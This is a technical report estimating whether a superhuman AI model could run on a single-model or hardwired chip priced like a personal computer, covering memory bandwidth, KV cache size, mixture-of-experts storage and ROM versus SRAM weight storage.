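# Chips Built to Run a Single AI Model: Could Superhuman AI Run on Hardware Priced Like a Personal Computer?

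## What a single-model chip is and what has to be estimated

A single-model chip is a computer chip designed to run only one particular trained AI model. Ordinary processors, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI today, load a model as data and can switch to a different one. Designers of a single-model chip give up that flexibility so they can tailor the memory and arithmetic to the numbers that make up one model. In the extreme case, a hardwired chip, the factory builds those numbers into the chip's physical structure, so nobody can change them.

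Chips built to run a single model already exist. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Ljubisa Bajic announced one for the Canadian startup Taalas in February 2026. The chip, the HC1, carries the small language model Llama 3.1 8B in its wiring. AMD, a large processor maker, agreed in August to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026). It has since completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion, according to the Russian-language report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

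The HC1's model is far from superhuman. The question is whether a future AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work could run on a single-model chip that costs about as much as a personal computer. Nobody knows how large such a model would be, so the answer can only be an estimate, based on a few facts about how language models run.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a long calculation with a very large number of constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes how, at each step, the model passes the latest token through all its layers, takes account of all the earlier tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and starts the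 calculation again. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the steps of a single answer cannot run at the same time.

Hardware can process a prompt faster per token than it can generate a reply, because the prompt's tokens are all known in advance and can be processed in parallel. This phase is called prefill. In the next phase, called decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. Decode usually accounts for most of the total time.

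This loop changes the text and the model's working memory, but the weights are the same for the millionth token as for the first. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes them as "frozen during inference", where inference means running a trained model. Fixed weights don't need rewritable memory, which is what makes a hardwired chip conceivable.

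### Why moving the weights limits the speed

Most of the arithmetic in decode consists of multiplying weights by numbers that represent the current token. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, then isn't needed until the next token, when it has to be moved from memory to the arithmetic units again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, identify this repeated movement as the central constraint on the hardware. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can be moved from memory to the arithmetic units each second.

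*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives round figures for a desktop processor, which performs about a trillion arithmetic operations a second but reads only about 50 gigabytes a second from main memory. To keep its arithmetic units fully used, it would need to do 20 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations, so each byte supplies only 4. A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights fills 4 gigabytes, all of which must be read for each token. Memory therefore limits the processor to at most 12.5 tokens a second, while its arithmetic units could handle about 62.

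In general, for one stream of text:

time per token ≈ the larger of (bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth) and (time for the arithmetic)

*LazyWeights* (2026) uses this formula with an extra term for models too large for the machine's memory, which have to stream some of their weights from slower storage for every token. The first term does not always set the speed. The paper also reports a small device on which arithmetic was the limit and smaller weights saved little time.

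Real hardware also doesn't always reach the bandwidth on its specification sheet. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, each serving a single stream. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak of 300 gigabytes a second, while the H100 reached 27% of its peak of 3,350. The H100 therefore had eleven times the nominal bandwidth but ran less than four times as fast. The bandwidth rule is best treated as an upper limit on speed, and actual speeds on fast hardware can fall well below it.

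Moving data also takes energy. Patel and Singh put the energy of a 64-bit read from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the processor. These figures are rough and describe an older generation of chips. At that rate, fetching 4 gigabytes takes about one joule, so doing it for every token at 100 tokens a second would draw about 100 watts for the fetching alone.

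A chip with its weights beside its arithmetic units avoids most of this traffic.

### The other terms

The simplest models use all their weights for every token. Many large models use a mixture of experts, meaning they contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few. The weights that one token uses are the active parameters. Mixtral 8×7B, in Patel and Singh's table of models, has 46.7 billion weights in total and 12.9 billion active. A mixture of experts helps speed much more than storage, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay accessible.

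The working memory is the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of intermediate result that it holds). It spares the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step, and it grows with each token:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds about 131 kilobytes to the cache. Patel and Singh's table gives 537 megabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for 128,000, which is more than the model's 16 gigabytes of weights. Other designs need much less. DeepSeek R1 has 670 gigabytes of weights but needs only about 1 gigabyte of cache per user at 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). Even a small cache has to be stored in memory that the chip can write to, however the chip is manufactured.

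Data centres ease the bandwidth problem mainly by batching. A server handles many streams at once and uses each weight for all of them before fetching the next, so many users share each fetch. The gain is limited because every stream brings its own KV cache, and *BS-Spec* (2026) finds that even with batching, the arithmetic per byte stays low under practical serving conditions. A machine on a desk gets hardly any of the gain. It typically serves one request at a time, as *EdgeAgent* (2026) observes, so each fetch benefits only that request. From here on, a running copy, or instance, means one stream with its own context.

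Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, all of which has to move for every token. At 4 bits it would fill 35 gigabytes. Patel and Singh report methods that reach three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, though the loss depends on the model and the method. Bajic concedes some loss of quality in the HC1, which mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights. Some models are trained from the start with weights that can only be −1, 0 or +1, which takes about 1.58 bits each. The published claim that these match ordinary models is based on a model with 2 billion weights, and a superhuman model would presumably be far larger.

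Mask ROM (read-only memory) is the classic way to put fixed numbers into silicon. A factory prints the layers of a chip through patterned plates called masks, and in a mask ROM the pattern encodes the data. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes a simple version for weights limited to −1, 0 and +1. Each weight has one transistor, which the mask connects to a positive line, a negative line or neither. Reading the line also does part of the arithmetic, since multiplying by −1, 0 or +1 means subtracting, skipping or adding. A designer could instead fit the circuits to one model but keep its weights in rewritable memory, which would leave room for corrections. Even a hardwired chip can include a little rewritable memory for an adapter (often a LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation"), a small set of changeable weights that adjusts the fixed model's behaviour.

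New masks are expensive. They are part of the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost, which covers the design, masks and testing that a manufacturer pays for once per chip design. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for hardwired chips made in an old and cheap manufacturing process, estimates that a set of masks costs $2–3 million. That adds about $250 to the cost of each chip if 10,000 are made, and about $2.50 if a million are made. The cost can be much higher for large models. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) calculates that hardwiring one in the straightforward way would take more than 200 sets of masks and cost about $6 billion. Divided among a million machines, that is $6,000 each, not including the silicon. The paper proposes a way around this problem, but the $6 billion figure shows why the price depends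 so much on the number of chips sold.

### What counts as superhuman, and what counts as cheap

This report uses "superhuman" to mean general ability, because a single-field standard was met years ago by chess programs, which now play at grandmaster level or above on an ordinary smartphone. The standard here is close to the one in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, which describes a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts and can also acquire new skills. A Google DeepMind scale, as summarised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is stricter and defines "superhuman" as outperforming every skilled human. The choice between these standards could affect how large the model must be, but no one can yet measure by how much. A weak model would meet neither standard, even if it wrote thousands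 of tokens a second.

"Priced like a personal computer" here means a complete machine for about $1,000 to $5,000 that draws at most a few hundred watts and runs one copy at a useful speed. The price range is a convention, and doubling or halving it would not change the method. The price includes the chip's share of the one-time cost, the memory, board, power supply and cooling, so the chip itself has to cost much less than the total. It excludes electricity and the developer's spending on training. For small models the target looks easy. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* projects a retail price of $200 to $500 for devices that hold 1.1 or 7 billion weights, although these are the designers' own estimates for hardware they had not built.

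The condition about speed is needed because almost any computer can run a model that fits in its storage if the user will wait. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 8B runs, though very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card. A useful speed has to exceed reading speed, because current reasoning models write long chains of intermediate thought before they answer. A fast reader takes in roughly 5 tokens a second, according to the newsletter article *AI baked into silicon*. At that speed, a model would need more than half an hour to write 10,000 tokens of thought, compared with under two minutes at 100 tokens a second. A useful speed is therefore at least some tens of tokens a second, and probably more for a system meant to do a professional's work.

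### Running a model and training it

All of this concerns running an already trained model. Training is a much larger job, and a hardwired chip cannot do it because training changes the weights.

Llama 3 8B illustrates the gap between the arithmetic needed to train a model and to run it. Patel and Singh estimate that its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, using a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token of training text, of which there were 15 trillion. Running the model takes about two operations per weight per token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Training therefore took as much arithmetic as writing 45 trillion tokens, which would take a machine writing 100 tokens a second about 14,000 years.

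A cheap machine that ran a superhuman model would not enable its owner to create such models. A company or state with a large data centre would still have to train the model first, and then either make the chips or let others have the weights. A very high training cost does not by itself show that the model is expensive to run, because the developer pays it only once, however many copies are made.

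### Why the answer matters

The most obvious reason to ask whether superhuman AI could run on hardware priced like a personal computer is cost. A $3,000 machine that runs around the clock for three years costs about 11 cents an hour. If it draws 300 watts, electricity at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour brings the total to about 16 cents. Expert work at that price would upset most assumptions about wages and who can afford research, legal advice or a cyberattack. At a hundred times that price, the effects would still be large, but they would come more slowly and favour people with capital.

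The answer also affects how easily governments could control superhuman AI. Ma and Patterson note that large models now need systems of many chips. Such systems are big enough for a government to find and inspect, so if superhuman AI always needs them, rules can still be enforced at data centres. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* asks how weak a computer would have to be for people to safely run any program on it. It rates a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, as almost certainly safe and the ten largest supercomputers as almost certainly dangerous, with a wide uncertain range in between. The post proposes limits on memory and arithmetic speed, but acknowledges that a processor with a language model built into its circuitry could probably do a lot with only 64 kilobytes of memory.

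It is less clear how far such systems would spread. *AI baked into silicon* points out that a hardwired chip in private hands has no usage log, and that its maker cannot withdraw or repair the model after the sale. But someone has to manufacture every chip, whereas people can copy a file of weights endlessly at almost no cost. Hardwired models might therefore move some of the control from the data centre to the chip factory, which needs new masks for each model. That would help little if the same weights also ran well enough on ordinary computers.

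### The order of the estimate

The estimate starts with what one running copy of the model needs: how many weights it must store, how many of them it uses per token, how much working memory it fills and how fast it must generate tokens. These requirements limit whether the weights can be stored in mask ROM, in rewritable memory on the chip or in separate memory chips. The HC1 can be used to check the calculations at this stage. The choice of storage determines the silicon area and the number of chips, which are combined with the one-time cost and the number of machines sold to estimate a price. That price is then compared with the price of an ordinary computer or a share of a server that batches many users. Since the superhuman model doesn't exist yet, the next step is to project future hardware and the model size needed for a given level of ability. The human brain then provides a rough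 cross-check, as the only working example of general intelligence on a small power budget.

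## Work out what one running copy needs

One running copy of a language model needs room for its weights, arithmetic for each token, a flow of weights to the arithmetic units, and working memory for the text so far. Four formulas give these amounts from figures that the developers of open models publish:

weight storage in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

arithmetic operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

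weight traffic in bytes per second = active parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 × tokens per second

KV cache in bytes per token of context = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

A running copy needs storage for every weight, but its arithmetic and weight traffic depend only on the active ones. The traffic formula applies to an ordinary processor running a single copy. On a hardwired chip, weight traffic is almost zero.

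The cache formula is the earlier one for a single token, where the 2 stands for keys and values. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel to compare the current token with the earlier text. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Heads can share keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 heads but 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would be without sharing.

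Long texts add to both the arithmetic and the traffic. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, includes the work of comparing the new token with every earlier one, which takes 4 × layers × heads × head size operations per earlier token. For Llama 3.1 8B that is about half a million operations, which hardly matters after a page of text. After 131,072 tokens it comes to 69 billion operations, over four times the 16 billion that the weights require. The processor also has to read the whole cache for each new token, so the full traffic is:

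memory traffic per second = (active weight bytes + KV cache bytes) × tokens per second

### Three open models

The table applies the formulas to Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the HC1, and to two mixtures of experts released with open weights in 2025. These are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. The inputs come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and *Kimi K2* (2025). To keep the columns comparable, the table uses 4 bits for every weight and 16 bits for every number in the cache.

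| | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 116.8 billion | 1,040 billion |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 5.1 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 36 | 61 |
| Weight storage | 4 GB | 58 GB | 520 GB |
| Operations per token, short context | 16 billion | 10 billion | 65 billion |
| Weight traffic at 100 tokens a second | 400 GB/s | 255 GB/s | 1,630 GB/s |
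| KV cache per token | 131 KB | 37 KB | about 70 KB |
| KV cache at 131,072 tokens | 17.2 GB | 4.8 GB | about 9.2 GB |

Two of the cache figures need more than the plain formula. For gpt-oss-120b, which has 8 key-value heads of size 64, that formula gives 74 kilobytes per token, but half the model's layers use only the latest 128 tokens. Only the other 18 layers keep adding to the cache, so it grows half as fast. Estimating the cache for a model with mixed layers like this requires adding it up layer by layer, as the general formula in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) does.

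Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, in which each layer stores one compressed list of numbers per token instead of separate keys and values for each head. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 70.272 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, which works out to 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. K2 has the same number of layers and a similar attention design, so the table assumes that it also stores 576 numbers per layer. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* lists the same layer count and type of attention for a later version with a context of 256,000 tokens. On the same assumption, a full context would need about 18 gigabytes of cache.

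The storage formula can be checked against a real file. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each. If the other 2.1 billion weights take 16 bits, the formula gives 65.2 gigabytes. The published size is 60.8 GiB, which is 65.3 gigabytes. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte, and mixing up the two units is an easy way to be slightly wrong.)

This mixture of precisions affects traffic much more than storage. Experts account for 98% of the stored weights but only about 70% of the active ones, and the other 30% are stored at 16 bits. By the same arithmetic, generating each token requires reading about 5 gigabytes of weights rather than 2.6. At 100 tokens a second, the released file therefore needs about 500 gigabytes a second, more than a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama has more active parameters. A careful estimate of traffic uses the precision of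 the active weights, which can differ a lot from the file's average.

### Why a mixture of experts still has to store everything

For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, and Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384, plus one that every token shares. The machine still has to store all of them, so the storage formula needs total parameters. A common error is to use active parameters instead, which gives 2.6 gigabytes for gpt-oss-120b rather than 58, and 16 gigabytes for Kimi K2, which a good laptop could hold, rather than 520.

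Developers have good reason to keep adding experts. In Moonshot's experiments, models with the same number of active weights improved as the total number of experts grew. A model that used one expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much training arithmetic as a model that used one in 48 to predict text equally well. The successor, Kimi K3, goes a little further and uses one in 56. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active, and 16 of 896 experts selected per token. At 4 bits each, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes. Closed frontier models may be even larger, but their developers seldom publish the sizes.

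This design helps a single user more than a busy server. A copy serving one user fetches only the few experts it needs, while a server running a batch has to fetch many, because different streams use different experts, and fewer streams share each fetch. Zhao and colleagues report that personal computers with AI processors run DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion weights, 21 billion of them active, at nearly 20 tokens a second, while conventional models of similar ability run at fewer than 10. Ma and Patterson are less enthusiastic about the trend because the extra experts increase the memory a system needs and the communication between its parts.

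When weights are hardwired, a mixture-of-experts design mainly saves power. Each weight has its own circuit, and the circuits of an unselected expert hardly switch, so they produce little heat. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* proposes chips that hold gpt-oss-120b this way. In the paper's simulations, the weight circuits take up 69% of each chip's area but use only 25% of its power, which the paper attributes to the idle experts. A conventional model of the same size would switch all its circuits for every token and be much harder to cool.

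A mixture of experts saves bandwidth, but this is worth little to a hardwired chip, which doesn't move its weights anyway. It doesn't save storage, and a hardwired chip needs silicon for every weight it stores. At any moment about 97% of the expert circuits for gpt-oss-120b are idle, though the buyer has paid for all of them. So a mixture of experts suits hardwiring if silicon area per weight is cheap, but a smaller conventional model of equal ability could be the better choice if area is expensive.

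### The KV cache can outgrow the weights

Llama 3.1 8B needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes of cache per token, or 128 KiB, so its longest context of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB (about 17 gigabytes). Its weights take about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so one copy running at full context needs about 21 gigabytes.

The cache also takes time to read. Singh derives the context length at which a processor reads as many bytes of cache as of weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, with everything at 16 bits and one stream, that length is 122,500 tokens. Storing the weights at 4 bits cuts the bytes read for them to a quarter but leaves the cache unchanged, so the length drops to about 31,000 tokens.

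On a hardwired chip, the cache makes up nearly all the memory traffic from the start. Suppose such a chip ran Llama 3.1 8B and kept the cache in ordinary memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second. With a full context, it would have to read 17.2 gigabytes for each token, so it could not exceed 6 tokens a second, however fast its weight circuits were. A superhuman model that works through long documents or long chains of thought would hit the same limit unless its cache were much smaller.

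### Ways to shrink it

The largest savings come from the design of the attention layers, which developers choose before training. One method lets most layers use only recent text. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for personal devices in which three of every four layers use only the latest 2,048 tokens. The model also has only 2 key-value heads. By the formula, its cache grows by 13 kilobytes per token and reaches 1.8 gigabytes at 131,072 tokens, about a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, even though it has over three times as many weights. With that cache, the 100-gigabyte memory in the example above would allow about 55 tokens a second.

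Short attention windows and fewer key-value heads save time in proportion to the bytes they remove, at least in calculations. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) models a hypothetical version of gpt-oss with 5 trillion weights. Removing the short windows doubled the part of the attention time that grows with context, and using eight times as many key-value heads multiplied it by eight.

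Another approach replaces the growing cache in most layers with a memory of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one version, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up what its memory already holds under that token's key and writes in only the difference from the new value, while older material fades. Three layers in four use this method, and the fourth keeps a full cache. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion weights, the method scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than an earlier fixed-size method. That comparison doesn't measure how much a model loses by giving up full attention in those layers.

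Kimi K3 has 69 such layers and 24 with a growing cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates its cache at 24 GiB for a million tokens, against 2.5 TiB (about 2,600 GiB) if all 93 layers used conventional attention, a 107-fold saving. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar size, 22.9 GiB, but a saving of about 13-fold, because its baseline is Llama 3.1 70B, whose heads already share their keys and values eight to one. Since claimed savings depend heavily on the baseline, bytes per token are a safer comparison. K3 needs about 25 kilobytes per token.

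DeepSeek also compresses the cache along the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at one million tokens its models need about 2% as much cache as a common design with 8 key-value heads of size 128 at 16 bits. Storing most of the numbers at 8 bits nearly halves the cache, and the new attention layers account for most of the remaining reduction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the successor model, with 552 billion weights in its main network, needs only about a quarter as much cache at run time as the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the developers' own figures, but the cache sizes follow from the layer designs and are easier to check than claims about quality.

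Software can still shrink an existing model's cache, either by storing the cached numbers with fewer bits or by discarding tokens that seem unimportant. Singh's survey cites one method that uses 3 bits per number with very little loss in text prediction, and another that keeps about a quarter of the tokens and stays close to full accuracy on sets of long-document tasks. Discarding tokens is riskier because the model can't recover them. If the answer to a question depends on one arbitrary line in a long document, accuracy can collapse.

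Shrinking the cache eightfold doesn't make an ordinary processor eight times faster, because it still has to read the weights. Singh calculates that for Llama 3 70B on one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, cutting the cache from 16 bits per value to 2 speeds up generation by 1.25 times at 128,000 tokens and 1.91 times at 512,000. These are theoretical limits that Singh did not test on hardware. A hardwired chip would come closer to the full eightfold speedup, as long as its speed was limited by reading the cache.

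On a single-model chip, the attention design comes with the model and is as permanent as the weights. Choosing the right model therefore matters more than anything the designer can do to the cache later.

How much context a copy needs is less certain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when software condensed its context each time it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with the full million tokens and no condensing. The part of its cache that grows with context takes about 7.4 gigabytes at 300,000 tokens, compared with 25 at a million. This is one test on one model, but it suggests that a copy can complete a long task without keeping all of it in memory.

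### How fast one copy has to be

For chat, a machine only has to generate text faster than the user reads, which is roughly 5 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues call 20 tokens a second "more than sufficient for personal use", which seems right for ordinary conversation.

Reasoning models need far more speed. OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average for each problem in the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Even at 20 tokens a second, writing that much takes about 17 minutes.

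Speed also affects how capable a machine is in practice. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the 2025 AIME problems with its reasoning set to low and 92.5% with it set to high. OpenAI finds that accuracy on most tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the reasoning's length, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of tokens. If a superhuman model gets part of its ability from long reasoning, users of a slow machine would have to either wait longer or do without that part of its ability.

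Agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools and reacting to the results, repeat this wait at every step. In an eight-hour day, one copy produces 2.9 million tokens at 100 tokens a second, but under 600,000 at 20. Nobody knows how many tokens a day of superhuman work would take, but current services give some guidance. The newsletter article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* lists an output speed of 62 tokens a second for Kimi K3, which Moonshot sells for long agent tasks. A target of 50 to 100 tokens a second therefore looks reasonable for one copy, though several hundred would be better for heavy reasoning.

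Agents also read a lot, and a chip's arithmetic speed can limit how fast they do it. If Kimi K2 reads 100,000 tokens of program code, the calculations with its weights alone take 6.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10 trillion operations a second would need about 11 minutes for these, and one ten times faster would need about one minute. A chip with only the 6.5 trillion operations a second that K2 needs to write 100 tokens a second would be frustratingly slow at reading, taking about 17 minutes for the same code.

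Published speeds often describe a whole machine serving many users, so they can be far higher than the speed of one copy. The hardwired design for gpt-oss-120b has a published speed of 249,960 tokens a second, but its 16 chips form a pipeline that works on up to 216 streams at once, so each stream gets about 1,157 tokens a second. That is still very fast, but a person running one copy would leave nearly all of the pipeline idle and could not use the spare capacity to speed up that copy.

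The same paper claims 5,555 times the throughput of an Nvidia H100, which implies that the H100 produced 45 tokens a second. At 5 gigabytes per token, the H100's bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second would allow up to 670 tokens a second for a single stream, and more in total with batching. The H100 would produce about 180 even at the 27% of peak bandwidth it reached in the tests of smaller models, so much of the claimed advantage probably comes from a weak baseline.

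## Choose where the weights are kept

A designer can keep a model's weights in separate memory chips, in rewritable memory on the processor, or in the fixed structure of the chip. Building the weights into the structure saves energy and usually space, but it limits what the owner can change later.

### Weights in separate memory chips

Most AI hardware keeps the weights in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main memory of ordinary computers. Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. In either case, changing the model only requires loading another file.

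The drawback is that every bit has to travel from one chip to another. Ma and Patterson give ballpark power and bandwidth figures for current memory, and the energy per bit follows from them:

energy per bit = memory power ÷ (bytes per second × 8)

A stack of HBM4, the newest kind, draws 40 watts and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, so it uses about 3 picojoules per bit. The same calculation gives about 7 picojoules for LPDDR5, the low-power memory in phones and thin laptops, and about 29 for DDR5, the usual desktop memory. The DDR5 figure fits Patel and Singh's older estimate, which works out to 20 to 40 picojoules per bit.

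Flash memory could hold far larger models. Ma and Patterson describe high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk and SK Hynix are developing it. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, enough for nearly all of Kimi K2 at 4 bits per weight, and would use at most about 6 picojoules per bit. Flash wears out when it is rewritten often, which hardly matters for weights but makes flash unsuitable for the KV cache.

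OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, also fetches its weights from HBM. OpenAI announced it with its partner Broadcom in June 2026. Jalapeño is a general chip for language models, though much of the press described it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, reject the press description. They visited the laboratory and saw the chip run DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss and the video game Doom. Its memory delivers 15.4 terabytes a second. At 3 picojoules per bit, reading at that rate would take about 375 watts, over half of the 700-watt rating given in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

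Jalapeño is not yet in volume production. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems this year, and Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually over 2027. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC 'Turin' CPUs as hosts* describes a deployment inside OpenAI.

### Weights in SRAM on the chip

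SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the same chip as the arithmetic units, so a bit travels only a short way. Groq and Cerebras both built processors that relied entirely on SRAM, and Cerebras made each processor from a whole silicon wafer. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 gigabytes of SRAM for the Cerebras design, which would hold Llama 3.1 8B many times over but not the 58 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM of both companies, which then had to add external DRAM. The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom’s ‘Jalapeño’ AI chip* reports that Nvidia now has an inference chip built under licence from Groq.

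SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. In the chip that Guan and colleagues designed for a 7-nanometre process, 37.5 megabytes of SRAM fill 24% of the chip's 56.9 square millimetres, a density of about 2.7 megabytes per square millimetre. At that density, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 1,500 square millimetres, which is more than the area of the largest ordinary chip. Kimi K2 would need almost a fifth of a square metre.

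### Circuits fixed to the transformer

The startup Etched fixed the type of model in its chip, Sohu, but left the weights changeable. Sohu is built for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* explains that dedicated, fixed circuits handle the transformer's matrix multiplications and the data movement that goes with them. ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса* describes a memory that combines SRAM and HBM, so fetching a weight should take about as much energy as on other chips. The same article reports that the chip runs at half the usual voltage, which saves energy in the arithmetic.

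Etched (2026) announced in June that it had working chips from TSMC's N4P process, a 4-nanometre technology, and over $1 billion in signed contracts. At the time, it was testing its first full racks with customers. A month later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, reported an investment at a valuation of about $10 billion. Etched lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba among the models its systems run. Mamba isn't a transformer, so if the list is right, the product is less specialised than the original idea.

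### How a ROM cell stores a bit

An SRAM cell normally has six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds the bit while the power is on, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. A ROM cell stores its bit as the presence or absence of a connection, so it doesn't need the loop.

The memory is a grid of rows and columns. To read a row, a decoder switches on that row's wire. Each column then outputs a 1 if a connected transistor links it to the row, or a 0 if the connection is missing. Each bit needs only one transistor. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ROM cell takes up about a third of the area of an SRAM cell on TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

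Using ROM instead of SRAM increases the density of a complete memory less than that of a single cell, because both kinds of memory also need decoders and output circuits. Guan and colleagues report 4.3 megabytes per square millimetre for a standard 7-nanometre ROM, only about 1.6 times the density of the SRAM on their chip. (They say their own design is 5.2 times as dense as standard ROM and 3.3 times as dense as SRAM, but their other figures imply that these two ratios are swapped.) The manufacturing process affects density more than the choice between ROM and SRAM does. The same kind of ROM stores 1.3 megabytes per square millimetre at 28 nanometres and 0.36 at 65.

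### ROMA, BitROM and TOM

Three research designs show how much further ROM for language models can be developed. None of the teams has made a chip, so the figures below come from design software and simulation.

ROMA stores Llama 3 8B at 2 bits per weight, or a 3-billion-weight Llama at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues save transistors by dividing the ROM's rows into blocks of four. Within a block, a column can hold only 16 different patterns of four bits, so the chip generates the outputs for all 16 once and wires each column to the one it needs. This design needs about a quarter as many transistors but much more wiring, and it shrinks the ROM by about 40%. The arithmetic circuits need many transistors and less wiring, so they share the same area as the ROM.

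The whole chip would measure 504 square millimetres at 7 nanometres, draw 33.1 watts and generate up to 24,100 tokens a second with the 8-billion-weight model. Its speed drops by about half once the context reaches 4,000 tokens, but stays above 10,000 tokens a second. The chip can't hold a context much longer than that, because the cache shares 288 megabytes of SRAM with the adapter. Even 4,000 tokens looks optimistic, since Wang and colleagues assume 16-bit numbers in the cache, which would then need 537 megabytes. The design's 2 bits per weight is also below the three or four at which an ordinary model loses little accuracy.

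*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that stores two weights in each transistor, for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. Each end of the transistor connects to one of three lines, one for each value. When the transistor switches on, the circuit reads at one end the voltage of the line connected to the other. Reading in the opposite direction gives the second weight. The circuit skips weights of 0, so they need almost no arithmetic. The design is for a 65-nanometre process and the model Falcon3-1B. In simulation it performs 20.8 trillion operations per joule at 0.6 volts, but only a quarter as many at 1.2 volts. The paper doesn't report tokens per second or total power.

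BitROM's abstract gives its density as 4,967 kilobytes per square millimetre, but the paper's comparison table gives the same number in kilobits, which is the correct unit. The claimed tenfold gain over an earlier design only works if both figures are in the same unit, and Guan and colleagues independently list that earlier design at 0.06 megabytes, which matches the 487 kilobits in the table. If the figure were in kilobytes, BitROM would be 14 times as dense as a standard 65-nanometre ROM, although each of its transistors stores only about three times as much. The paper's estimate of 16.71 square centimetres for the ROM in a 14-nanometre version has a similar error. A billion three-valued weights fill about 320 square millimetres at the corrected density, and shrinking the process from 65 to 14 nanometres would reduce that to about 15, so the intended unit must be square millimetres.

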